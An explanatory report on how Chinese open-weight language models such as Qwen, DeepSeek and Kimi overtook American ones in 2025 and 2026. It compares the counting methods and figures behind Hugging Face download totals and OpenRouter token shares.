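# How Chinese open-weight AI models overtook American ones in downloads and token share in 2025

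## What happened in 2025 and what exactly was overtaken

In the summer of 2025, open-weight language models from Chinese companies, which anyone can download, passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. They also came to process more text than American open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. American companies kept their lead in closed models, which the public can't download, and closed models still handled most of OpenRouter's traffic that year.

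### The terms

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can run it, change it and build products on it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and people use it through the owner's app or a paid interface that lets other programs call the model.

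"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), notes that many people reserve "open-source" for models whose developers also share training data and code, which few do. For the four Chinese model families it profiles, the brief lists the weights, architecture and code as open, but not the training data. Most Hugging Face downloads are now of models that don't disclose their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many writers ignore the distinction between the two terms. For example, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of OpenRouter's records, calls a model open source whenever its weights are public.

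Public weights also let outsiders train a model further for their own purposes. The result is called a derivative model, and the original is its base model. In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) calls the leading US open-weight model at the time. Its base model is DeepSeek-V3, which is Chinese. A repackaged model takes less work to make, because it is only a copy that someone has converted or compressed to run on other software or a smaller machine.

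Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. A download there is a request for a model's files by a person or a program, and the site does not record what happens to the files afterwards. OpenRouter records actual use. It passes developers' requests to the models they choose and logs the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. Aubakirova and colleagues count both input and output tokens. In 2025 OpenRouter offered more than 300 models, open and closed, so a token share means little unless the reader knows which total it is a share of. Chinese models can have most of the open-model tokens but only a small part of all tokens in the same week.

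### The companies

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which still funds it. Three other Chinese startups are relevant: MiniMax, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM). In the United States, Meta publishes Llama, Google publishes Gemma, OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, and the chipmaker Nvidia publishes Nemotron. The main European developer is the French company Mistral.

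Google and OpenAI keep their strongest models closed, while Chinese companies mostly publish theirs. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. A comparison of open models by country therefore includes China's best models but leaves out America's.

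### From Mistral to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest chronology. It follows about 1,500 open language models and was written for the ATOM Project, a campaign for stronger American open models. Its record begins in November 2023, when Europe led solely because of two Mistral models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B (the B stands for billions of parameters). The lead passed to the United States with Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, and the more popular Llama 3.1, released that July. Chinese labs had started out by building on Llama. *2025 Open Models Year in Review* (Brand and Lambert, 2025) describes the open-model community of 2024 as relying mostly on Llama 3 and looking ahead to its successor.

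Alibaba released Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024, and developers began to choose it over Llama and Mistral as a base for their own models. DeepSeek followed with V3 on 26 December and R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, on 20 January 2025. When investors reacted to R1, Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. R1 also led more Chinese AI companies to release open models. Until then, most had kept their models closed, according to Hugging Face.

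Llama 4 and Qwen3 both came out in April 2025, Qwen3 on the 29th. In June, Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5, though its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July, Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on 28 July, and Qwen3 was updated the same month. Lambert and Brand place the crossover in total downloads in late July, amid these releases.

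OpenAI's gpt-oss, its first open-weight release in almost six years, came out in August. (Lambert and Brand give September, but Willison (2025) quoted test results for it on 6 August.) The strongest American response of the year therefore came days after Chinese models had overtaken American ones.

### Why it happened

*8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a piece from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects AI, says the Chinese models pulled ahead mainly because they are the smartest open models available. It treats licences, model sizes and documentation as secondary factors.

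Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Using these ratings, Lambert and Brand find that the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and stayed ahead through January 2026. The company Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of benchmark tests and combines the scores into its Intelligence Index. The leading Chinese open model also moved ahead on that index late in 2024.

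The size of the Chinese lead is less clear than the most quoted figure suggests. On 4 December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese labs above gpt-oss-120b, the top American open model on Arena. Several of the 22 are versions of the same model, and only three beat gpt-oss-120b's score of 59 on the Intelligence Index, listed in the same table: Kimi K2 Thinking at 66 and two Qwen3 models at 62. Arena voters preferred the Chinese models' answers, but the American model was near the top on benchmark tests and small enough to run on a single high-end Nvidia chip. Meinhardt and colleagues also warn that developers can game Arena.

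Chinese open models still led American ones on benchmarks, and they have kept that lead since 2025. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, six points behind Kimi K2.6. On 3 December, two days after Amazon released its open model Ergo, Raschka (2026) repeated the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a newer Artificial Analysis scale designed to track progress over time.

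| Date | Best Chinese open model | Best American open model | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 66 | gpt-oss-120b, 59 | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 48 | Artificial Analysis |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | Ergo, 323 | Raschka |

Artificial Analysis changes its tests from time to time, so scores can be compared only within a row. Raschka also converts the last row into days, finding that a closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's score 177 days earlier. This puts the two countries' open models about three months apart. Both trail the best closed models by more than older tests had shown. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its main index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one went from 3 points to 12.

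Frontier quality is a good explanation for the shift in use on OpenRouter, where developers pay someone else to run the large models, but it is not enough on its own to explain the shift in downloads on Hugging Face. The order of events fits. The Chinese models took the lead in ratings about seven months before they took the lead in total downloads, and a running total lags because it includes downloads from earlier years. But the top-ranked models are mostly not the ones people download. In Lambert and Brand's data, about three quarters of downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. GLM and Kimi rank near the top on Arena, yet Interconnects AI likens the adoption of such newcomers to a rounding error.

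The range of model sizes explains part of the Chinese lead. Qwen3 came in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on modest hardware, to 235 billion. Qwen accounts for 44% of downloads of models below 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek for 47% of those above 250 billion. Lambert and Brand credit the 2024 success of Llama 3, an American model, to the same two features that people now cite for Qwen, its range of sizes and its permissive licence.

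Alibaba and DeepSeek loosened their licences around the time Chinese models overtook American ones. Alibaba had restricted the use of two sizes of Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. DeepSeek then released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that allow nearly any use. Moonshot added one condition for Kimi K2, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Hugging Face argues that R1's licence let companies put it straight into their products. That seems right for R1, but looser licensing can't fully explain Qwen's growth, because Qwen was already gaining on Llama as a base model under the older, more restrictive terms.

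Aubakirova and colleagues emphasize the pace of releases as well as quality. On OpenRouter, use of open models jumped when a major one came out and stayed up after the first weeks, which suggests that developers were using them for real work rather than trying them out of curiosity. Developers there can switch models easily, and families that stopped improving tended to lose share. The number of releases did grow, with Baidu going from none on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. But a new release is usually also a better model, and these data can't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of quality. The explanation also fits downloads poorly, since Llama models were still the most downloaded Western ones at the end of 2025, though Meta had stopped updating them.

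After Llama 4, Meta's models plateaued on Hugging Face, and by August 2025 they had dropped out of OpenRouter's ten most-used open models. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that the open models people talk about, once almost always Llamas, now all come from China. Meta's stall probably made the crossover earlier and the gap wider, but it did not start the shift to Chinese models. Qwen2.5 was winning over developers seven months before Llama 4 appeared, and DeepSeek V3 had passed the American models on Arena four months before.

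Meinhardt and colleagues explain DeepSeek's appeal differently. They argue that users chose V3 and R1 because the models were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, not because they were the best for every purpose. The models are cheap to run partly because of their design. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token (22 billion of 235 billion in the largest Qwen3), which lowers computing costs. US limits on chip exports gave Chinese labs a strong reason to economise. This explanation differs from Lambert's mostly because the two answer different questions. Price and freedom to modify are reasons to choose an open model over a closed one. Once a developer has made that choice, the obvious pick is the best open model that fits the hardware, and in 2025 that model was usually Chinese.

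### Four different claims

"Chinese models overtook American ones" can mean at least four things. The first three belong to 2025, and the fourth does not.

- Chinese open models have more downloads. Lambert and Brand date this to late July 2025, counting all downloads of language models since November 2023.
- Developers build more derivative models on Chinese base models. This began in early 2025: Meinhardt and colleagues report that from January, new derivatives of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models outpaced those of the major American and European ones.
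- Chinese models process more tokens than American ones among open models on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand see a large lead by the summer of 2025.
- Chinese models process more tokens than all American models on OpenRouter, closed ones included. This first happened in the week of 9 to 15 February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US... What’s the Reason?* In 2025 it was not close. Closed models from outside China averaged about 70% of tokens over the year to November, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) finds only one Chinese model, MiniMax M2, among the top nine in the week that ended on 24 November 2025.

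## Hugging Face downloads: how they are counted and what they show

The main studies of Hugging Face downloads differ in what they count as a download, which models they include, how they treat automatic traffic and how they assign models to countries. All of them put China ahead of the United States, but the lead is narrow in some and wide in others.

### From a file request to a national total

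A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. The weights of a large model can fill dozens of them, and a small file, usually config.json, describes the model's structure. If the site counted every file, one person copying a large model would register as dozens of downloads. To avoid this, the servers count only requests for certain "query files", by default config.json, according to the site's documentation page *Models Download Stats*. Such a request counts as a download whether or not the user then fetches the weights. A HEAD request, which retrieves only information about a file, also counts. Software may send one to check that its stored copy is current.

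The ordinary figures also count repeat requests by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. A company whose test server loads a model 500 times a day can therefore add 500 downloads a day. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used internal records that count at most one download per user, per model, per day, so the same server would add only one a day.

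They include models of every kind with at least 200 downloads. These 851,000 models account for 97.6% of all downloads. Text generators made up about a fifth of the 2025 downloads in their sample of popular models, slightly less than image generators. Lambert and Brand instead track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and embedding models (which turn text into numbers, for example for search). They argue that small specialised models can dominate download figures while having little effect on technological progress.

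Automatic traffic is harder to deal with. vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M as part of its automated tests, though hardly anyone uses the model. To screen out such cases, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This rule also affects the national comparison, because their shares for the latest year cover only models created between August 2024 and August 2025. That period starts just after the release of Llama 3.1 and just before that of Qwen2.5, so it excludes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has more downloads than any other model of its size in Lambert and Brand's data.

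Lambert and Brand instead removed abnormal spikes from each model's daily series, but only in the figures Hugging Face supplied, which cover the period up to 10 July 2025. Since then, their own program has recorded the public totals every day, and they add the new downloads without filtering. This change in method falls within weeks of China passing the United States. At the end of July the gap was only 23 million downloads, so a different filter might move the crossover by a few weeks, but it is much less likely to explain the gap of 428 million in March 2026. A user on Hugging Face's forum also reported, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, that cumulative totals sometimes fell, which is another weakness of counts built from daily differences.

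Both studies assign a model to the country where the organisation that released it is headquartered. Under this rule, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B is Chinese even though it is built on Meta's Llama. Cogito v2.1, which an American company built on DeepSeek-V3, would be American. Longpre and colleagues add separate categories for unaffiliated users and for international or online groups.

Neither study sorts downloads by the downloader's location, so a Chinese lead doesn't show that American or European developers switched to Chinese models. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on the site, finds that a model typically gets the most use from developers in the region that produced it.

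### What the counts show

In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models had 97 million cumulative downloads in March 2025, and American models had 177 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million, and European models 163 million.

Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese total. They passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads against 323.7 million, and had 942.1 million by March 2026. China's other developers had roughly 208 million combined, less than a third of the American total.

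Lambert and Brand also count derivative models, which they identify from the label in which an uploader names the base model. They include only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude repackaged copies. China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and Qwen alone had 69%. Automated tests don't produce derivatives, so this count is useful as a second kind of evidence, but spam can distort it. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filter.

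Longpre and colleagues find a much smaller lead. Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American ones had 15.8%. Unaffiliated users had 33.8% and online groups 23.8%, so more than half of the downloads went to models that the study assigns to no country.

Two other counts are widely quoted. The Decoder reported a Chinese share of 44.2% and an American share of 27.9%, taken from the public dashboard that accompanies the study by Longpre and colleagues. Hugging Face's Spring 2026 report gives China 41% of the past year's downloads. Its text has no American figure, but daily.dev's summary of the report, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives an American share of 36.5% for February 2025 to February 2026. In August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still giving 41% as the figure for "the past year", according to The Next Web's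 *American models broke into Hugging Face*, but that figure probably dates from the March report.

The simplest way to compare these figures is to calculate the Chinese share of combined Chinese and American downloads. For Longpre and colleagues, this is 17.1 ÷ (17.1 + 15.8), or 52%. For Lambert and Brand, it is 1,150 ÷ (1,150 + 723), or 61%.

| Count | What it covers | China | United States | China's part of the two |
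|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of models created August 2024 to August 2025, repeat requests removed | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Spring 2026 report (Hugging Face; US figure from daily.dev) | Downloads on the site, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Dashboard, from The Decoder | All kinds of models, public download figures | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | 61% |

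### Why the lead varies

Much of the difference between 17% and 44% comes from downloads attributed to neither country. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues, unaffiliated users and online groups account for 57.6% of the total. On the dashboard they account for 21.1%, which leaves a much larger share for China and the United States. Lambert and Brand don't use this category.

Repeat requests also affect the counts. Longpre and colleagues explain that the dashboard relies on public download data, which are less precise than the internal records behind the paper. The dashboard shows 2.7 billion downloads for China alone, while the paper's records hold 2.2 billion for all countries since 2020. The narrowest Chinese lead in the table comes from the data without repeat requests, and the two widest come largely or wholly from public counts. Automatic requests may therefore account for some of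 the wider lead, but these counts can't confirm it because they also cover different models and periods.

Downloads of a repackaged model count toward whoever repackaged it, not the original developer. The most downloaded publisher in the paper's latest year, with 16.4% of downloads, is lmstudio-community, an online group that is neither Chinese nor American. It converts other developers' models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers. DeepSeek has 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%. A download of the group's copy of a Qwen model adds to the online share, not to China's. The top models include examples from both countries, including a repackaged copy of the Chinese video model Wan 2.1, with 1.2% of downloads, and a converted copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with 1.0%.

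A later version of the paper explains how Longpre and colleagues credit downloads of models derived from other models. They trace each model back through its listed parents until they reach one with no listed parent, and credit the download to that model's maker. If an uploader lists several parents, the first gets the credit. If the uploader lists none, the download stays credited to the uploader. China's 17.1% and America's 15.8% come from a table that doesn't use this tracing. The 1.3-point lead is small beside the 16.4% held by a single repackager, so the table alone is weak evidence that China was ahead. The paper's charts of national shares over time do use the tracing, and they also show China's share rising and the American share falling.

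The direction is believable because the counts have different biases. Lambert and Brand's running total includes the years when Llama led, which favours the United States. The one-year window favours whoever has released popular models recently, which in 2025 meant China. The two studies agree on the order, but they aren't fully independent because every count in the table comes from the same website's records.

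### What downloads miss

Small models account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand count. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all the models the two track from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Some of this is real demand, because small models are cheap and run on ordinary machines, but some of it comes from software testing. Programmers set up automated tests that run whenever someone changes the code, and a test that requires a language model usually loads the smallest suitable one. Lambert and Brand suspect that the effect is stronger for models with unusual designs, since tests may use one small model to represent all the others of that design. Nobody has published an estimate of how many Qwen downloads come from testing. Hugging Face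 accepts that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, but it holds that the trend towards them is real and notes that developers also release far more small models than large ones. The typical top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times the downloads of one above 100 billion.

Other errors make download counts understate use. A company can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and use it to answer millions of people. Cloud providers store copies too, and their customers never contact Hugging Face. Developers can also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. The missing ModelScope downloads probably lower China's total more than America's. The effect of stored copies on the national comparison is unknown, because it depends on which models large companies run, and download data don't include that.

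Interconnects AI calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best available. Lambert and Brand defend the metric by saying that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. This seems fair for countries, because derivative models and OpenRouter's token counts both moved towards China. It is less convincing for companies, because DeepSeek is far ahead of Qwen on OpenRouter but far behind it in downloads. Longpre and colleagues more cautiously treat downloads as a proxy for relative attention and reuse, and warn against reading national shares as measures of geopolitical strength or commercial value.

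The Spring 2026 report says that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. But in the paper by Longpre and colleagues, that percentage is for 2,875 models, which include every model that ranked in the weekly top 200 at any point over five years.

### Comparing models of the same size and age

Raw totals favour small models and old ones. To correct for both, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

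RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C10(b, t)

D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. The benchmark, C10(b, t), is the number of downloads that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class, b, has at the same age. A score above 1 means that a model is ahead of its benchmark. The benchmark uses the tenth-ranked model rather than the average because a few hugely popular models would distort an average. There are seven size classes, and scores are calculated at fixed ages from 7 to 365 days.

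Sixty days after release, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were about level by the usual measure, with 6.3 million and 6.5 million downloads. But the benchmark at that age was about 1.5 million for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters and about 475,000 for models of 100 to 250 billion, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.1 and gpt-oss-120b scored 13.7. After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads and a score of 20.3. DeepSeek V3.2, in the class above 250 billion, scored between 0.41 and 0.59 throughout its first 90 days.

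The data support Lambert and Brand's view that American models are relatively popular only for the two high-scoring models they cite, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Among Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20.2 after 30 days, though it fell to 7.4 by day 90, and Kimi K2.5 climbed from 1.6 to 9.6 over its first 90 days. Gpt-oss-120b also has little competition in its class, where the next four models by total downloads are all Mistral releases from 2024. A score of 20 is easier to reach against a low benchmark.

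DeepSeek V3.2 scored low, with 648,000 downloads after 90 days, but an appendix to the same report gives it 16 million by 23 May 2026, the fourth-highest total in its class. Nearly all of its downloads must therefore have come after the first 90 days. The report doesn't explain the jump, and the download counts don't show whether it came from real users or automatic requests.

### The latest counts

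In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported this as the total for the past six months and compared it with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) attributed the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face's report of 14 August.

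The figure of 3 billion Qwen downloads isn't comparable with the Google and Meta figures because it includes downloads from sites that theirs leave out. This is true whether it covers six months or Qwen's whole history. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article reposted by the Chinese trade body CCPIT, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope. The article also says Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026. That number is comparable, and it is still nearly five times Google's and nine times Meta's.

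Hugging Face's figure also can't be treated as a continuation of Lambert and Brand's series, in which Qwen had 942.1 million downloads from November 2023 to March 2026. Downloads have grown quickly, but Hugging Face may also be counting Qwen models that Lambert and Brand exclude, such as embedding models.

Derivative counts also vary with the definition. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. In a passage that Constellation Research quotes, Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August, 2.6 times Meta's total, and put the growth at 180 to 210 a day. At that pace the total would have reached between 171,000 and 174,000 by 1 December. Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report, published that day, gave a figure of more than 170,000, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Developers have evidently kept building on Qwen at about the same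 rate since the summer.

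## OpenRouter tokens: how they are counted and what they show

OpenRouter's token counts are better evidence of use than download counts. But they cover only one company's customers, and news reports often give percentages without identifying the total they refer to.

### From a request to a token share

OpenRouter forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and logs the time, the model, that company and the number of tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed billions of these records without seeing the prompts. They label a model Chinese if its developer is in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan, so a DeepSeek model running on servers in Texas counts as Chinese.

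Most of the tokens are input. By late 2025, the average request had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, and requests about code often had more than 20,000 input tokens. A program that sends a lot of code to a model adds far more to the count than a person asking a question, so a model's share of tokens can differ from its share of users or requests.

Chinese models' share depends just as much on which models the total includes. Chinese open models had nearly 30% of all OpenRouter tokens, including those that went to closed models, in their best weeks of 2025. In January 2026 they had 72.7% of the tokens that went to the ten most-used open models.

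### The figures for 2025

The study by Aubakirova and colleagues covers more than 100 trillion tokens, and most of its results are for November 2024 to November 2025. Chinese open models started from a weekly share as low as 1.2% of all tokens and averaged 13.0% over the year. Open models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%. By this measure, Chinese models did not lead over the year, even among open models. They may still have led American open models, because the 13.7% includes Mistral and other developers outside the United States.

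The same study's totals for the ten largest developers of open models favour China much more clearly.

| Chinese developers | Trillion tokens | Other developers | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 | Meta | 3.96 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.59 | Mistral | 2.92 |
| MiniMax | 1.26 | OpenAI | 1.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.18 | TNGTech | 1.13 |
| Moonshot AI | 0.92 | Google | 0.82 |
| Total | 23.32 | Total | 10.48 |

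The Chinese developers have 69% of these tokens. The three American ones have 6.43 trillion, little more than a quarter of the Chinese total.

The study doesn't explain why its averages differ from its totals, but the averages may give every week equal weight. If Chinese models handled 5% of 1 trillion tokens in one week and 25% of 7 trillion in a later one, their average weekly share would be 15%, but their share of all the tokens would be 22.5%. OpenRouter was growing quickly, and the Chinese gains came mostly in the second half of 2025, so equal weighting would make the Chinese share look smaller than it was.

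Developers outside the top ten could also account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. None of them can have more than Google's 0.82 trillion tokens, so it would take at least 16 non-Chinese developers of nearly Google's size to close a gap of 12.8 trillion. The totals are the better measure of who processed more text over the year, and by that measure Chinese open models were well ahead of American ones.

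Lambert and Brand's monthly series shows a larger shift, with the Chinese share rising from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave them data only for each month's ten most-used open models. This limit favours developers such as DeepSeek, whose customers concentrate on one or two models, over those with many models in moderate use. It also explains how Meta's share could fall from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model was left in the top ten.

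A single release can change token shares substantially. DeepSeek had up to 75.6% in June 2025 and 31.1% the following January. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% by January. Free access could explain much of that rapid rise, but Lambert and Brand don't report whether the model was free at the time. Without it, Chinese models would still have had a majority that month, with 45.5 of the remaining 72.8 percentage points, or 62%.

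### Passing all American models in 2026

At the end of November 2025, OpenRouter was handling 7.18 trillion tokens a week, and one of its top nine models was Chinese. Reports agree that Chinese models first passed American ones, closed models included, in February 2026. One report dates this to the week of 9 to 15 February. Another, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), put MiniMax M2.5 in first place that month with about 1.7 trillion tokens a week, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with just under 1 trillion.

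Chinese models did not hold the lead continuously from then on. BestHub's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* describes the week of 16 to 22 March as only the third in a row, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* says that Chinese models passed American ones several times after February. Yicai Global counted the week that ended on 22 November as the 30th in a row, so the current run began in the week of 27 April.

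For that week in November, Yicai Global reports 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones, out of 210 trillion on the whole platform. The remaining tokens, almost 80 trillion, are far too many to belong to European and other models, so the two sums evidently cover only the nine most-used models, six Chinese and three American. The figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) have the same limit. American models are listed at 21.8 trillion tokens for a week in September, including 18.2 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. If that sum were complete, all the other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have shared 3.6 trillion.

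The first reports already presented Chinese models' share of the top ten models' tokens as their share of all tokens. In February, Dataconomy wrote that Chinese models accounted for 61% of total token consumption, but that percentage is their 5.3 trillion tokens divided by the 8.7 trillion that went to the top ten models.

We can still tell from these partial sums whether Chinese or American models were ahead in some weeks. The upper limit in the table is what American models would have processed if they had handled every token not in the Chinese sum, which is an extreme assumption. The October figures come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

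| Week in 2026 | Top Chinese models | Top American models | Whole platform | Upper limit for all American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | 7.4 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 20.4 trillion | 13.0 trillion | BestHub |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 trillion | 21.8 trillion | 127 trillion | 65.8 trillion | Yicai Global |
| 5–11 October | 86.7 trillion | 19.0 trillion | 172 trillion | 85.3 trillion | Chu |
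| 16–22 November | 111.2 trillion | 19.2 trillion | 210 trillion | 98.8 trillion | Yicai Global |

In October and November, the top Chinese models alone had more than half of all tokens, so Chinese models led overall. In March the top Chinese models had only 36%, so the top models' totals don't show which country's models led overall. The February date is uncertain for the same reason. The leading Chinese models passed the leading American ones then, but Chinese models as a whole may have passed American models some weeks later.

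Estimates agree that Chinese models lead in tokens but differ on the size of the lead. KrASIA, citing an OpenRouter report, says Chinese models accounted for 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 78% more than American models. In July, *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) put the Chinese volume at more than four times the American. Use was changing quickly, but estimates only a few weeks apart probably differ this much partly because they cover different sets of models.

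Week-to-week changes are unreliable too. Yicai Global reports that Chinese volume fell by 6.7% in the week to 22 November, although the three largest Chinese models together gained about 9 trillion tokens. The most likely reason is that other Chinese models dropped out of the top nine, so the total no longer included their tokens.

Some tokens cannot be assigned to a country because developers sometimes test models on OpenRouter under false names. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3-Flash, which first appeared as Ox Alpha. In late September another anonymous model, Space Bunny Alpha, reached third place with almost 14 trillion tokens in less than a week. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) reports speculation that MiniMax had made it. The totals for that week were 62.2 trillion tokens for China and 14.2 trillion for the United States, so China would still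 have led if the model had turned out to be American.

### The 58% figure for American companies

In July 2026 several outlets reported that Chinese models were handling about 58% of the tokens used by American companies. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* attributes the figure to OpenRouter's data and calls it a record, three times the level of mid-January. It also reports that Chinese models overtook American ones among these customers in March and briefly reached 63% in the first week of July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) has nearly the same numbers but credits "roughly 60%" to Bloomberg and 63% to the financial site GuruFocus. All these figures seem to come from the same OpenRouter data rather than from separate estimates.

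A CNBC report gave lower figures. HumanProgress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* quotes the report as putting Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens above 30% every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%, after an average of 11% over the previous 12 months. Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* dates the report to 7 July. CNBC's figures are consistent with the higher ones if its data ended before July, since Chinese models' tokens on OpenRouter more than doubled in June.

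The percentage is Chinese models' share of the tokens that American companies send through OpenRouter. It doesn't measure what share of American companies use Chinese models, or how much of those companies' total AI use goes to Chinese models. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* mistakenly presents CNBC's numbers as a share of all OpenRouter traffic. Aubakirova and colleagues locate customers by billing address. If OpenRouter did the same here, the figure leaves out American companies that pay through a foreign office and includes foreign companies that pay through an American one.

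### Cheap, free and repeated tokens

Chinese models cost much less to use. The consultancy Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $25, about 89 times as much. Customers paying the lower price can afford to use tokens less sparingly, for example by sending longer documents or letting a program try a task several times.

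Many of the tokens cost less than the list price. When a program sends the same text again, as coding tools do at each step of a long task, the company running the model can reuse its earlier work and charge a lower "cache read" price. OpenRouter still counts the repeated tokens in full. According to Yicai Global, cache reads made up about 90% of the volume of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September, at around 0.6 US cents per million tokens. Chu reports 41 trillion tokens for this model in the week of 5 to 11 October. If the proportion was still 90%, about 37 trillion of them were cache reads, more than a fifth of all the tokens on OpenRouter that week, and customers paid roughly $220,000 for them. An enormous number of tokens can therefore bring in very little money. This doesn't show that repeated text created the Chinese lead, because American models have cache reads too.

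Free offers affect token counts more abruptly. Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly tokens to free versions of a Chinese model, Tencent's Hy3, and an American one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Free access can therefore raise either country's total. In March the second most-used model on OpenRouter was a free version of the Chinese Step 3.5 Flash. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of a chart of programming requests because the company had been giving its model away.

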